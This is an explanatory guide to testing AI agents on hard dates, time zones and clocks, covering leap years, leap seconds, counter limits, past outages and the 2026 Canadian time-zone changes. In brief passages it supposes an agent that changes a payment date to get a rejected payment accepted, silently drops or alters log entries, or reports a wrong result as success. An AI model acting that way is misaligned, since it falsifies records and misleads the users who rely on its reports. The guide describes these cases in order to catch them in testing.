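# Testing AI agents on difficult dates, time zones and clocks

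## How computers and agents tell the time

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools such as a shell, a calendar or a web browser. Many of these tasks depend on dates, such as booking a call with a colleague abroad, sending an invoice at the end of the month or running a backup every night. Ordinary software has long handled such work correctly on most days but failed on a few, such as leap days, nights when clocks change and days when a counter exceeds its maximum value. Agents inherit these faults from the software they use, and they make other mistakes because a language model has no clock and its training text may be many months old.

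A tester checks how an agent handles difficult dates by giving it a task, controlling the date and time it receives, and comparing its result with an answer worked out beforehand. Most of the ideas behind these tests come from timekeeping and predate AI.

### UTC, offsets and time zones

Software computes local times from Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), which the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) produces. UTC runs at the same rate as atomic time and, according to BIPM's *Draft Resolutions* (2026), is the basis of civil time in most countries. Civil time is the date and time set by law and custom in a place, including any clock changes.

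An offset is the difference between a local time and UTC at a given moment. At noon UTC in January, clocks in New York show 07:00, so the offset there is -05:00. In July, during daylight saving time, they show 08:00 and the offset is -04:00. A date and time with an offset identifies exactly one instant.

A time zone is a region's history of offsets and clock changes, together with the changes expected in future. Two zones can therefore share an offset for only part of the year. Denver and Phoenix are both at -07:00 in January, but by July Denver has moved to -06:00, while Phoenix, which does not observe daylight saving time, is still at -07:00. If an agent books a weekly 09:00 call for a client in Denver and stores only the offset -07:00, the call will come an hour late from the second week of March, at 10:00 by the client's clock. Abbreviations are even less reliable. According to IANA's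 *Theory and pragmatics of the tz code and data*, CST means one thing in North America and another in China, and IST can refer to India, Ireland or Israel.

Most software relies on the time-zone database (tzdata), the public record of time-zone rules. Volunteers maintain it under the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA). IANA's *Time zone and daylight saving time data* lists Android, iOS, macOS and Windows among the database's users. Each main entry has a name such as America/New_York and covers a region whose clocks have all agreed since 1970. Starke County in Indiana has its own entry because it switched from central to eastern time in 1991 and switched back in 2006.

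Entries for the future are only predictions, since governments can change the rules. IANA gives the case of a meeting at 13:00 on 1 October, Dublin time. If software converts that to UTC on the day of booking and keeps only the result, and Ireland then changes its daylight saving rules, the meeting lands at the wrong hour. Keeping the local time together with the name Europe/Dublin avoids the problem, provided that the computer receives the new rules. Often it receives them late. A new release of the database typically comes out every few months, distributors then have to test it and ship it, and some older devices never get it at all. Two machines can therefore give different answers to the same question, and a tester should write down which release each of them has. (The releases have names like 2022a, a year and a letter.)

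### Unix time and fixed-width counters

Computers usually store a moment as a number. Unix time is the count of seconds since 00:00:00 UTC on 1 January 1970, leaving out leap seconds, so every day adds exactly 86,400. The starting point of such a count is called its epoch. The years 1970 to 1986 contain 17 × 365 ordinary days and four leap days, 6,209 in all, and 6,209 × 86,400 is 536,457,600. The last second of 1986 is one less, 536,457,599. OpenBSD's manual page *time2posix, posix2time* gives this as the value prescribed by POSIX, the standard for Unix-like systems.

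The count is the same in Denver and Dublin. Time zones matter only when software converts between the count and a local date.

Epochs and units vary between systems. Unix counts seconds from the start of 1970, JavaScript counts milliseconds from the same date, and GPS counts from 6 January 1980. A program that reads a present-day count of seconds as milliseconds gets a date in January 1970.

A counter with a fixed number of bits has a largest value. For a signed 32-bit integer, this is 2³¹ − 1, or 2,147,483,647, which Unix time reaches at 03:14:07 UTC on 19 January 2038. One second later, a counter that wraps around drops to −2,147,483,648, which converts to a date in December 1901. New systems typically use 64 bits, enough for billions of years, but 32-bit fields remain in older file formats and databases. An agent can run into the limit well before 2038, for instance when it enters a loan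 that ends in 2040.

### Leap years

The Gregorian calendar, the civil calendar of most countries, adds a 29 February to every year divisible by 4, except those divisible by 100 but not by 400. So 1900 was not a leap year, 2000 was, and 2100 will not be. The rule gives 97 leap years in every 400 years and an average year of 365.2425 days.

Code that checks only for divisibility by 4 identifies leap years correctly from 1901 to 2099, so the program may go out of use before anyone notices the fault. Code that includes the exception for centuries but omits the one for multiples of 400 gets 2000 wrong. Either fault can cause errors before the year in question, when a program calculates with future dates. For example, a program that checks only for divisibility by 4 will count one day too many in a 99-year lease signed in 2026, because it treats 2100 as a leap year.

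### The missing hour and the repeated hour

On 8 March 2026, clocks in New York went from 01:59:59 straight to 03:00:00, leaving a missing hour. A reminder set for 02:30 that night was set for a time that did not exist. Some software libraries move such a reminder to 03:30, some raise an error, and some accept the time without an error. The day lasted 23 hours, so "24 hours later" and "the same time tomorrow" meant different things.

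On 1 November 2026 the clocks went back from 01:59:59 to 01:00:00. The hour repeated, so 01:30 came twice, first at 05:30 UTC with the offset -04:00 and again at 06:30 UTC with the offset -05:00. A log entry that reads 01:30 without an offset could refer to either. A job that started at 01:50, before the change, and finished at 01:10, after it, took 20 minutes, but subtracting the clock times gives minus 40 minutes.

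### Leap seconds

Atomic clocks keep steadier time than the Earth's rotation. Since 1972 timekeepers have occasionally inserted a leap second, which appears as 23:59:60 UTC, to keep UTC within 0.9 seconds of the time given by the Earth's rotation. Dickinson (2026), in *The Leap Second is History. Long Live the 'Leap Hour'*, counts 27 leap seconds, the last at the end of 2016. There will probably be no more, because on 15 October 2026 the General Conference on Weights and Measures, the international body that makes the final decision, voted to let UTC run without them from 20 May 2027. Luo (2026), in *国际计量大会决定取消闰秒*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, gives the new limit on the gap between UTC and the Earth's rotation as 3,600 seconds.

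Computers were a large part of the reason. Unix time has no separate number for the leap second, 23:59:60. Officially, the POSIX clock stops for that second, but IANA explains that in practice clocks either advance very slowly during it or run slightly slow for a while before and after it. Companies chose different methods, so their systems were out of sync with one another. Timekeepers also worried about having to remove a second, called a negative leap second, which has never been done. A workshop in March 2025 put the probability of needing one by 2035 at 30%, and BIPM reported that preparing for it might cost industry about as much as preparing for the millennium bug.

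The 27 leap seconds already inserted remain part of the official time record. The 2001 edition of POSIX, quoted in the mailing-list post *New definition of "Seconds Since the Epoch" in POSIX*, defines Unix time as a value that "approximates" the seconds elapsed since the epoch. The software writer aphyr points out that the standard in effect requires clocks to be 27 seconds off. This is harmless for most of an agent's work, but it matters if a test requires exact elapsed seconds. From the start of 2016 to the start of 2017, Unix time advanced by 31,622,400 seconds, while 31,622,401 seconds actually passed, so the test question has to specify whether to count the leap second.

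### Wall clocks and monotonic clocks

A computer's wall clock gives the date and time of day. It can go backwards when an administrator resets it or a time server on the network corrects it. When the clocks change in autumn, local time repeats, but the underlying Unix count continues to rise. A monotonic clock, which is used to measure durations, only counts forward, usually from the last time the machine started. It cannot give the date, and its reading is meaningless on another machine or after a restart.

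Suppose a job starts when the wall clock reads 10:00:00 and runs for 40 seconds, but halfway through, a correction sets the clock back by 30 seconds. The wall clock reads 10:00:10 when the job ends, so the job appears to have taken 10 seconds, while the monotonic clock shows that 40 have passed. If the correction had been a full minute, the job would appear to have ended 20 seconds before it began. In Python, the two clocks are `time.time()` and `time.monotonic()`, and programmers often use the first to measure durations.

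The local time that a program displays also depends on a setting. On Unix-like systems this is the environment variable TZ, which any user can change, and IANA notes that POSIX offers a program no tamper-proof way to learn the system's local time. Testers can therefore easily switch a single program from Denver time to Tokyo time without changing the rest of the machine.

### Where an agent gets the time

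A language model turns input text into output text. The program around it is called the harness. In a typical task, the harness sends the model instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. The model returns a tool call, such as the shell command `date`. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the text and calls the model again, repeating this until the model returns a final answer. The model does nothing between calls, so if a weekend passes between two of them, its input won't show this unless the harness or a tool adds that information.

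A model's information about time therefore comes from its training, its instructions or a tool. Its training data contains little or nothing from after a date called the knowledge cutoff. For example, in 2022 the General Conference set 2035 as the latest date for ending the leap second, and IANA's documentation still gives that year. A model with a cutoff in the summer of 2026 has no record of the October vote and may well answer 2035 unless it looks up the current date for the change. Answers about time zones can be outdated for the same reason when the law changes. A model can only guess today's date from training alone.

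Many harnesses put the date into the agent's instructions when a session starts, and it stays the same unless the harness updates it. If a session begins at 23:50 on 31 December and runs past midnight, the instructions will then give the wrong year. The date may also lack a time zone, even though two different dates are in use around the world for most of any given day.

An agent can get the current time from a tool, but the tool reports the time on the machine where it runs. Cloud servers commonly use UTC. When it is 18:00 on 28 February 2027 in Denver, `date` on such a server will show 01:00 on 1 March, and an agent that has to file something "by the end of the month" may conclude that it has missed the deadline. Calendars, web pages and file timestamps add more dates, which may not agree. A tester has to control all of these dates, or at least record them, to be able to tell whether a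 wrong date in the result came from the model, the harness or the tool.

### Why dates suit testing

One practical advantage of dates as test material is that a tester can run the same task on two dates and change nothing else. For example, a tester can give an agent the instruction "run the backup at 02:30 New York time every night for the next week" with the clock set to 6 February 2026, and again with it set to 6 March 2026, when the week ahead includes the hour New York skips as its clocks go forward. The March run crosses a boundary date, which is a date or moment at which a rule of the calendar, a time zone or a counter changes behaviour. The February run has only ordinary dates. Model output varies from run to run, so a single pair proves little, but if an agent regularly succeeds in February and fails in March, the clock change is the likely cause.

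Testers can also compute the right answer to most questions with a well-tested date library and a stated release of the time-zone database, without a human judge. Comparing the agent's result with that answer helps to catch silent failures, which are wrong results that raise no error and that the agent reports as success, such as an invoice with the wrong due date. Some questions have no single right answer. One month after 31 January could be the last day of February or a day in early March, and a backup due at 02:30, in the hour skipped when clocks go forward, could run earlier, later or not at all. In those cases the tester has to state the rule in the task or accept more than one result.

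Testers can list the difficult dates in advance. They can work out every 29 February from the leap-year rule, calculate the last second a counter can hold, and look up clock changes in the time-zone database. DateTime::TimeZone, a Perl library, includes a script that generates test cases for each clock change in the database. Future clock changes are the least certain entries, because a government can still cancel them.

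## Choosing test dates: counters, leap days and leap seconds

Past failures are a good source of test dates. Companies that publish post-mortems (accounts of what went wrong) often identify the calculation that failed, and a tester can then work out which other dates would trigger the same fault.

A tester can set the agent's clock to such a date or put the date in the task, for instance as the last day of a contract. The second method is much easier and is enough to trigger many of the faults below.

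### Two-digit years

To save storage, early programmers often kept only the last two digits of a year, so 1999 became 99 and 2000 became 00. A program using these digits would calculate the age of someone born in 1965 as 99 − 65 = 34 in 1999, but as 00 − 65 = −65 in 2000. Companies and governments spent years repairing such code before 1 January 2000, and most of the faults they missed were minor. For example, the website of the US Naval Observatory, which keeps time for the US military, gave the date as 1 January 19100. Several programming languages return the year as the number of years since 1900, which is 100 for 2000, and some programs put "19" in front of that number.

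A fault in Sheffield, England, did more harm. A hospital computer there miscalculated the ages of pregnant women from January to May 2000. Because the risk of Down's syndrome depends on the mother's age, 154 women received wrong risk assessments. This was a silent failure, since the program raised no error.

Many Year 2000 repairs kept two-digit years and added a rule for guessing the century. Python, for example, reads 69 to 99 as 1969 to 1999 and 00 to 68 as 2000 to 2068. If an agent applies this rule to an old staff list, it reads a birth date of 12 March 1970 correctly but changes 12 March 1965 to 12 March 2065. It would then calculate the second employee's retirement at 67 as 2132 instead of 2032. Other software uses different cutoffs, so the tester has to look up the rule for the library in use. For Python, the test dates should include birth years on both sides of the cutoff, 1968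 and 1969. If the tester can set the clock, 1 January 2000 is also worth adding for old code.

### Microsoft Exchange on 1 January 2022

On 1 January 2022, many organisations that ran their own Microsoft Exchange mail servers stopped receiving mail. Exchange scans messages for malware, and each scanner update had a version number made up of two digits each for the year, month and day, followed by a four-digit serial number. The first number of 2022 was therefore 2201010001. The software tried to store it as a signed 32-bit integer, which has a maximum value of 2,147,483,647. The conversion failed, the scanner crashed and messages piled up in a queue. Microsoft said the fault was in the version check, not in malware detection.

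Numbers from the last day of 2021 began with 211231 and were still below the limit. A number just above the limit would begin with 2147 or 2148, and there is no month 47 or 48, so the fault could only appear when the year changed. Microsoft's repair included an update numbered 2112330001, in effect dated 33 December 2021, to stay below the limit.

Agents often create identifiers like this for invoices or backups. A tester can ask an agent to number a day's invoices in this format and add them to a database table whose key is a signed 32-bit integer. The task works for invoices dated 31 December 2021 but fails for any date from 1 January 2022 onwards, so the ordinary date in this test has to be a past one. An unsigned 32-bit field holds values up to 4,294,967,295, which delays the failure until 1 January 2043, when the first number would be 4301010001.

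### The GPS week rollover of April 2019

GPS satellites broadcast the date as a week number plus the time elapsed within that week. The original signal has ten bits for the week number, enough for 2¹⁰ = 1,024 values, after which the count returns to zero. That happens every 7,168 days, or a little under 20 years. Starting from 6 January 1980, the count returned to zero on 22 August 1999 and again on 7 April 2019, and the next time will be 21 November 2038. (These dates are in GPS time, which is now 18 seconds ahead of UTC. By UTC the 2019 rollover came at 23:59:42 on 6 April.)

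The week that began on 29 November 2026 was GPS week 2,447, which the satellites transmit as 399 (2,447 − 2,048). They also transmitted 399 for the weeks beginning 30 August 1987 and 15 April 2007. Receivers typically use a date built into their software to choose among these weeks, so on some devices the rollover error occurs 1,024 weeks after that built-in date instead of on the official rollover day.

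In April 2019, GPS receivers without a working correction for the week-counter rollover jumped back to August 1999. New York City's municipal wireless network, which linked traffic lights and police licence-plate readers, went down for days. A receiver with the wrong week can still give the right position and time of day, so a wrong date may be the only visible sign.

Agents are likely to meet this fault in device data, such as a vehicle log. To test the 7 April 2019 case, a tester can take a log for that month, move every date from the 7th onwards back by 7,168 days and ask the agent for the month's mileage. An agent that filters by date without inspecting the records will leave out 24 of the 30 days and still report a plausible total.

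### The 2038 limit

A signed 32-bit count of Unix time reaches its maximum, 2,147,483,647 seconds, at 03:14:07 UTC on 19 January 2038. That is 24,855 whole days plus 11,647 seconds. The years 1970 to 2037 contain 68 × 365 = 24,820 days plus 17 leap days, or 24,837 in all. The remaining 18 days run to the start of 19 January 2038, and the 11,647 seconds add 3 hours, 14 minutes and 7 seconds. In New York it will still be 22:14:07 on 18 January when the counter reaches its maximum. If the counter wraps around, the next second becomes 20:45:52 UTC on 13 December 1901.

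Software has already failed because of this limit. In AOLserver, a web server, the usual timeout for database requests that should never expire was one billion seconds, nearly 32 years. From 01:27:28 UTC on 13 May 2006, adding a billion seconds to the current time exceeded the limit, so the calculated expiry time fell in the past and the program crashed.

A tester can copy this by asking an agent in December 2026 to issue a certificate valid for twelve years and then list all expired certificates. The new certificate should not be on the list. If the tester can set the clock, starting a run a few minutes before 03:14:07 UTC on 19 January 2038 also tests code that stores the current time.

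The Network Time Protocol (NTP), which many computers use to set their clocks, counts seconds from the start of 1900 in an unsigned 32-bit field. That field returns to zero at 06:28:16 UTC on 7 February 2036.

### Azure on 29 February 2012

The best-documented leap-day failure hit Microsoft's cloud service, then called Windows Azure. Microsoft's *Summary of Windows Azure Service Disruption on Feb 29th 2012* (2012) traces it to an error in calculating a certificate's end date. Azure ran its customers' applications on virtual machines, and a helper program in each machine created a certificate when it first started. The certificate, valid for one year, protected passwords and keys on their way to the machine. The program calculated the end date by adding one to the year in the current date. On 29 February 2012 this gave 29 February 2013, which does not exist, so the program could not create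 the certificate and shut down.

Azure's automatic recovery then spread the problem. The software on each physical server waited 25 minutes for the helper program to make contact, then restarted the virtual machine. After three failures, or 75 minutes, it reported the server's hardware as faulty. Azure moved that server's virtual machines to healthy servers, where they needed new certificates and failed again. Automatic recovery stopped when the number of failed servers in a cluster of about 1,000 reached a set limit, which prevented further damage.

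The fault began at midnight UTC, 16:00 on 28 February at Microsoft's headquarters. Developers found the cause at 18:38 local time. At 18:55 the company stopped customers worldwide from deploying or changing applications, which it had never done before. Most customers could do both again by 05:23 the next morning.

By then, the engineers had caused a second outage. Seven clusters had been partway through a software update when the fault struck, and at 02:47 the engineers sent a repair to every server in those clusters at once. The repair contained an incompatible networking component and cut off all the clusters' virtual machines, including healthy ones. The engineers had tried it on one server, where the virtual machines started and looked healthy, but had not checked whether those machines could reach the network. Microsoft did not report all services healthy until 02:15 on 1 March.

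An agent that renews subscriptions or certificates can easily repeat Azure's mistake. In Python, changing the year of 29 February 2028 to 2029 raises an error. JavaScript returns 1 March 2029 without warning, and adding a year in the PostgreSQL database gives 28 February 2029. The next test date is 29 February 2028, with a task such as renewing a subscription for one year. The task should state which end date is correct. A tester copying the Azure case should set the clock by UTC, as Azure did. A tester could also base a diagnostic task on the post-mortem, in which the agent receives the server logs from a leap day and has to say whether the hardware is at fault.

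### The Zune on 31 December 2008

A test on 29 February would not have caught the fault in the Zune, Microsoft's portable music player. On 31 December 2008, the players with 30 gigabytes of storage froze when their owners switched them on. The clock software stored the date as a number of days since the start of 1980 and used this loop to find the year:

```
while (days > 365) {
    if (IsLeapYear(year)) {
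        if (days > 366) {
            days -= 366;
            year += 1;
        }
    } else {
        days -= 365;
        year += 1;
    }
}
```

The loop subtracts one year's days at a time until at most 365 are left. On 31 December 2008 it reached 2008 with 366 days left. The loop continued because 366 is more than 365, but it could subtract a leap year's 366 days only if more than 366 were left, so the count never changed and the loop ran forever. A day later the count was 367, so the loop could subtract 366 and move on to 2009. Microsoft told owners to let the battery run down and switch the player on again after noon GMT on 1 January.

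The next date of this kind is 31 December 2028. A tester can give an agent a year-end reporting script that contains the loop and see whether the agent stops the script and finds the cause, or waits until the session ends. Another useful test is a script that allows for only 365 days, which may finish normally but leave the last day's sales out of the total. The agent then has to compare the total with the underlying records to find the error.

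### Fuel pumps in New Zealand on 29 February 2024

On 29 February 2024, twelve years after the Azure outage, self-service fuel pumps across New Zealand stopped accepting card payments for much of the day. Invenco, which supplied the payment terminals, blamed a leap-year fault but did not publicly explain what went wrong in the code.

Testers can therefore reproduce only the symptom. They can set the clock to 29 February 2028 and ask an agent to pay a bill through a simulated payment service that rejects every transaction dated that day. The agent should report that the payment failed, but it might instead change the date to 28 February to get the payment accepted, which would leave a false record in the accounts. The test should check the recorded date as well as the agent's final message.

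### Linux servers on 30 June 2012

Timekeepers inserted a leap second at the end of 30 June 2012, and many Linux servers immediately ran at full processor load. Dickinson lists LinkedIn, Reddit and the airline Qantas among the companies that had problems.

The fault was in the operating system's kernel. To insert the leap second, the kernel set its wall clock back by one second but did not update the separate record of that clock used for timers. The timers were then one second ahead, so any pause due to end within the next second ended at once. Java applications and MySQL databases, among others, request many short pauses in a loop. Without the pauses, the loops ran continuously and used all the processor time. Administrators could stop this by using the `date` command to set the clock to the time it already showed, which made the kernel update the timers.

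Reproducing the fault requires a leap-second flag as well as a clock set to 30 June 2012, because the kernel inserts a leap second only when the flag is set. A time server normally supplies the flag. Linux's own tests include a program, leap-a-day, that sets it every day. For most agent tests, it is simpler to give the agent logs in which the load jumps at 00:00 UTC on 1 July 2012 and ask for the cause.

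### Cloudflare on 1 January 2017

Cloudflare runs a network that handles traffic for many websites, including the DNS lookups that turn a site's name into a numerical address. At midnight UTC on 1 January 2017, just after the most recent leap second, some of these lookups began to fail. In *How and why the leap second affected Cloudflare DNS*, Graham-Cumming attributes the failures to the assumption that time cannot go backwards.

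For some lookups, Cloudflare's software had to query another server inside the company. It timed the answers so that it could favour the fastest servers. To do this, it read the wall clock before and after each query and subtracted the first reading from the second. Answers normally took a few milliseconds. If the clock went back one second during a 4-millisecond query, the result was −996 milliseconds. The software averaged many measurements, so one such result had little effect, but several made the average negative. The software then passed the average to a random-number function that stops with an error when it receives a negative number.

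At its peak, the problem affected about 0.2% of DNS queries to Cloudflare and caused errors in fewer than 1% of web requests. Engineers had a fix running on one machine by 00:55 and ended the problem everywhere by 06:45. The fix kept negative values out of the records. At least one other company had trouble that night. Strowes's *Reviewing the 2016 Leap Second* mentions a bug report from Cisco about certain versions of its network software.

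The software was written in Go, whose standard time function had no monotonic reading at the time. Go added one later in 2017, so the same subtraction is now safe there, but it is still unsafe in Python with `time.time()`. The date to use for historical logs is 31 December 2016, but a tester can cause the fault on any date by setting the clock back one second while an agent's script is timing a group of servers. The script should report no negative times and still choose the fastest server.

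### The vote to end leap seconds

In October 2026, the General Conference voted to end leap seconds from 20 May 2027, according to Xinhua's *La CGPM décide de mettre en œuvre un UTC continu* (2026). The draft resolution that BIPM published before the meeting raises the maximum difference between UTC and UT1, the time given by the Earth's rotation, from 0.9 seconds to an hour, so timekeepers have no reason to insert leap seconds for centuries. Luo confirms that the adopted resolution has the same limit.

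The draft does not specify how to correct UTC if the difference ever reaches an hour. It argues that people can live with such a gap because clocks in many countries already differ from solar time by more than an hour, and daylight saving time regularly moves clocks by an hour.

Estimates of how long the difference will take to reach an hour vary widely, but all are too long for agent tests to need to cover that date. The draft's estimate is that UTC will stay continuous for "several centuries". Patrizia Tavella, the head of BIPM's time department, put it at more than 3,000 years in a Xinhua report on the eve of the vote. A rough calculation supports the shorter estimate. According to Dickinson, the length of a day grows by 2.3 milliseconds per century as the Earth's rotation slows. If the day now lasts exactly 86,400 seconds and this rate holds, the difference after T centuries is about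 42 × T² seconds, which reaches 3,600 after roughly 930 years.

The change comes eight years before the 2035 deadline in CGPM's *Resolution 4* (2022). The committee that prepares the conference's decisions approved the earlier date in 2026 (CIPM, 2026).

The main reason for hurrying was that the Earth has recently been spinning slightly faster, which raised the prospect of a first negative leap second. Clocks would have skipped from 23:59:58 to 00:00:00, so a job scheduled for 23:59:59 might not have run, and some timeouts would have expired a second early. No operator had ever used the code for a negative leap second in service, and even positive ones exposed new faults after decades of use. The draft describes critical infrastructure, including transport, power and telecommunications, as "largely unprepared". Operators would also have had little time to get ready, because timekeepers announce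 leap seconds only about six months ahead. Another worry in the draft is that some organisations might abandon UTC for the time of a satellite navigation system, leaving the world without a common standard.

That danger has now almost certainly passed, so testers can leave negative leap seconds off their lists. The International Earth Rotation and Reference Systems Service (IERS), which announces leap seconds, ruled one out for the end of December 2026 in a bulletin forwarded to an IANA mailing list (Parenti, 2026, *Fwd: Bulletin C number 72*). The next customary date, the end of June 2027, comes after the new rule takes effect. According to IERS, UT1 and UTC differed by only 0.228 milliseconds on 8 September 2026.

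### Leap-second tests that still matter

Old records still contain leap seconds. APNIC Labs' *A Postscript to the Leap Second* gives the time of the last one as 23:59:60 UTC on 31 December 2016, and a log from that night may have entries with that timestamp. Python's standard `datetime` type accepts only seconds from 0 to 59 and raises an error for 60. An agent importing the log might drop the entry, or change its time without telling the user. The test should compare the number of entries before and after the import, and check what the agent reports about any change.

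Conversions between UTC and GPS time also depend on the date. GPS time was 17 seconds ahead of UTC throughout 2016 and has been 18 seconds ahead since the start of 2017. An agent that applies today's difference to a 2016 recording will be off by one second, which is enough to put events from two devices in the wrong order. Logs from the hours around a leap second need particular care because companies handled it differently, so their clocks could disagree by a large fraction of a second.

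Some old code assumes that leap seconds will keep coming. The developers of gpsd, a widely used program for reading GPS receivers, expected another by the end of 2022 and used that expectation to reject dates that seemed too far in the future. None came, and from 24 October 2021 the affected versions subtracted 1,024 weeks from the correct date and reported March 2002. An agent that maintains old code should be able to find such assumptions when a user asks what the 2026 vote will break. The task should include the text of that decision.

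Other code assumes that UT1 and UTC never differ by more than 0.9 seconds. This matters for pointing telescopes and for the radio stations that broadcast the difference. According to BIPM, the International Telecommunication Union is studying changes to the broadcast code, and equipment that cannot be replaced sooner may have until 2040. The day the difference first exceeds 0.9 seconds will be a new boundary date, but nobody can calculate it yet. Testers can instead use an artificial difference, such as 1.2 seconds, and check whether the agent's program accepts it.

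### Test dates from counters and the calendar

The table collects these dates, with one row for the leap-year exception for centuries. Times are in UTC unless the table says otherwise.

| Date | Mechanism | Symptom | Task for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2000; birth years 1968 and 1969 in data | Two-digit years | Negative ages, or dates a century off | Calculate retirement dates from an old staff list |
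| 1 January 2022 (signed) or 1 January 2043 (unsigned) | A number built from the date exceeds 32 bits | Failed conversion, stalled queue | Number a day's invoices and add them to a table with a 32-bit key |
| 7 April 2019 and 21 November 2038, GPS time | Ten-bit week number returns to zero | Dates 7,168 days too early | Total a month's mileage from a vehicle log that crosses the rollover |
| 7 February 2036, 06:28:16 | NTP's count of seconds returns to zero | Dates near 1900 | Sort a set of NTP timestamps from both sides of the limit |
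| 19 January 2038, 03:14:07 | Signed 32-bit Unix time reaches its maximum | Dates in 1901, or immediate expiry | Issue a twelve-year certificate in December 2026, then list expired ones |
| 29 February 2028 | Code adds one to the year | An error, or an end date the user did not choose | Renew a subscription for one year under a stated rule |
| 29 February 2028 | A payment service rejects the date | Failed payments | Pay a bill and report the result without changing the date |
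| 31 December 2028 | Code mishandles day 366 | Endless loop, or a missing last day | Run a year-end report and check its total |
| 28 February 2100 | Code treats 2100 as a leap year | Later dates off by one day | Give the date one day after 28 February 2100 |
| 1 July 2012, 00:00 | Linux timers run one second ahead | Full processor load | Find the cause from server logs |
| 31 December 2016, 23:59:60 | A valid timestamp has 60 in the seconds field | Rejected or altered records | Import a log and account for every entry |
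| Any date, with the clock set back one second | Code measures durations with the wall clock | Negative durations, crashes | Time several servers and choose the fastest |

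## Choosing test dates: time zones and clock changes

Clock changes are harder to plan for than leap days or counter limits because governments sometimes alter them with a few weeks' notice. Until software receives the new rules, it gives local times that are usually an hour wrong. This happened across western Canada in 2026.

### How a change in law reaches a device

After a government decides to change its clocks, the maintainers of the time-zone database add the new rule and publish a release. Operating system makers then include the rule in an update. Some applications read the rules from the operating system, while others carry their own copy, which needs a separate update. A delay at any step leaves some machines with the old rule.

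British Columbia gave more notice than most governments. On 2 March 2026 the Government of British Columbia (2026) announced that clocks would go forward on 8 March and stay there, which left eight months to prepare for 1 November, when they would otherwise have gone back. The new rule for the time zone database was written but still awaiting release on 1 April, when Lee (2026) asked about it on the database's mailing list in *B.C. Permanent Daylight Savings*. The person who replied called the timing "a bit of a balancing act", because border towns such as Cranbrook might choose differently and other provinces might follow.

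The province legally moved to permanent -07:00 on 9 March, but IANA's *Time Zone Database Release 2026b* (2026), which introduced the rule, deliberately dates the change to 1 November. It does so because two widely used Unicode products, the CLDR data set and the ICU software library, could not handle the legal date. The offset is the same either way, since clocks in Vancouver were already at -07:00 from 8 March. The choice of date affects only whether software labels the months between the two dates as daylight saving time.

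Microsoft planned to send the new rule to Windows 11 from September and to other versions from October, according to SmarterTools' *British Columbia and Permanent Daylight Savings Time*. *How Windows manages time zone changes*, a repost of Microsoft's advice to administrators, says such changes can arrive with the security update on the second Tuesday of each month. The second Tuesday of October 2026 was the 13th, so a computer that missed that update could easily still have the old rule on 1 November.

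Applications add their own delays to time-zone updates. The PostgreSQL database includes a copy of the time-zone rules, which Lane (2026), in *pgsql*, updated to release 2026c. SiteMinder, a login system, uses the operating system's rules, according to Broadcom's *Time zone change for British Columbia (BC), Canada*. If only one set of rules is current, the two programs can differ by an hour on the same server.

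Before a test, the tester should therefore query each component separately. On most Linux machines, this command prints the offset that the operating system will use for Vancouver in December:

```
TZ=America/Vancouver date -d '2026-12-15 20:00 UTC' +%z
```

The new rule gives `-0700` and the old one `-0800`. A similar query to the database or calendar will show whether it agrees.

### Which parts of Canada stopped changing their clocks

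*Some older Google Home smart clocks can't tell the correct time* (Mehta, 2026) lists Alberta, parts of British Columbia, Manitoba, northwestern Ontario, Saskatchewan and Yukon as places that had recently adopted permanent daylight saving time. A tester who copied this list would get several places wrong. Saskatchewan has been on permanent standard time since 1966, and Yukon ended its clock changes in 2020, according to *Clocks from coast to coast to coast* (The Canadian Press, 2026). The list also omits the Northwest Territories and includes all of northwestern Ontario, though only part of that region made the change. "Parts of British Columbia" is fair, because some of the northeast was already at UTC-07:00 all year.

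Five places skipped a clock change for the first time on 1 November 2026. NetNewsLedger's *Western Canada wakes to new permanent time zones as clock changes end* (2026) lists them.

| Place | Decision in 2026 | Rule in the time-zone database | December offset, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most of British Columbia | Announced 2 March, in force 9 March | Release 2026b | -08:00, now -07:00 |
| Alberta | Confirmed 20 April, in force 18 June | Release 2026c, 8 July | -07:00, now -06:00 |
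| Northwest Territories | Followed Alberta; not yet official on 8 July | Only as comments in 2026c | -07:00, now -06:00 |
| Manitoba | Announced 17 September, proclaimed 25 September | Too late for 2026c | -06:00, now -05:00 |
| Part of northwestern Ontario | Regulation published in October | Too late for 2026c | -06:00, now -05:00 |

Release 2026a has the old rule for Vancouver, Edmonton and Winnipeg. Release 2026b corrects Vancouver, and 2026c also corrects Edmonton but still turns Winnipeg's clocks back. All three releases give the same times for these cities until 1 November, so a test run in October would not reveal the difference unless the task involved a later date.

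Even specialists did not foresee Manitoba's decision. In May, a message on the database's mailing list, *Manitoba DST survey underway*, said that a public survey would run until the end of August and the legislature would not sit again until 29 September, so clocks would probably go back on 1 November as usual. The premier instead announced the change on 17 September, as mySteinbach's *Manitoba will move to permanent daylight saving time* reported, and signed a proclamation eight days later. Software makers had about six weeks from the announcement to prepare for 1 November.

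Other provinces may follow. The Canadian Press reports that Quebec's government intends to abolish the clock change but had not decided by 28 October which time to keep. Ontario passed a law in 2020 to make daylight saving time permanent if Quebec and New York do the same. Testers who use Toronto or Montreal as a comparison should recheck the rules before each round of tests.

A tester can ask an agent for the UTC time of noon on 15 December 2026 in Vancouver and in Seattle. The answers are 19:00 and 20:00. For 15 October, an ordinary date, both are 19:00. A model with a knowledge cutoff before March 2026 will probably give 20:00 for Vancouver in December if it answers from memory, and so will a tool with release 2026a. The tester can tell these mistakes apart by running the task with an up-to-date tool and then with an outdated one.

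The test should compare offsets and ignore abbreviations, because sources label the same time differently. Release 2026b labels Vancouver's new time MST, while the Government of British Columbia's *B.C.'s new time zone (Pacific time)* (2026) uses PCT. The database uses CST for Edmonton's time, which the province calls "Alberta time".

Morocco is a useful contrast to Vancouver because an outdated machine gets its time wrong in the opposite direction. Morocco moves to permanent UTC on 20 September 2026, according to the announcement of release 2026c (IANA, 2026). Under the old rule, Casablanca would have been at +01:00 in December, so an outdated machine shows the time there an hour ahead, whereas it shows Vancouver's an hour behind. An agent that has learned from the Canadian case to move every event an hour earlier will increase the error in Moroccan events.

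### Temporary fixes and their limits

Microsoft published guidance for its products on 26 October, six days before the change. *End of seasonal clock changes cause problems for some Microsoft users* (Dabu, 2026) lists eight products with confirmed problems, including Outlook's calendar. Meeting-room devices running Teams showed a time one hour behind that of Windows, their operating system. The Register, quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft's Canada Timezone Troubles Leave Admins Fixing Calendars, Pretending They're In Bogota* (2026), reported that Microsoft expected a fix for SharePoint servers on 10 November and one for Power Pages, a website builder, on 12 December.

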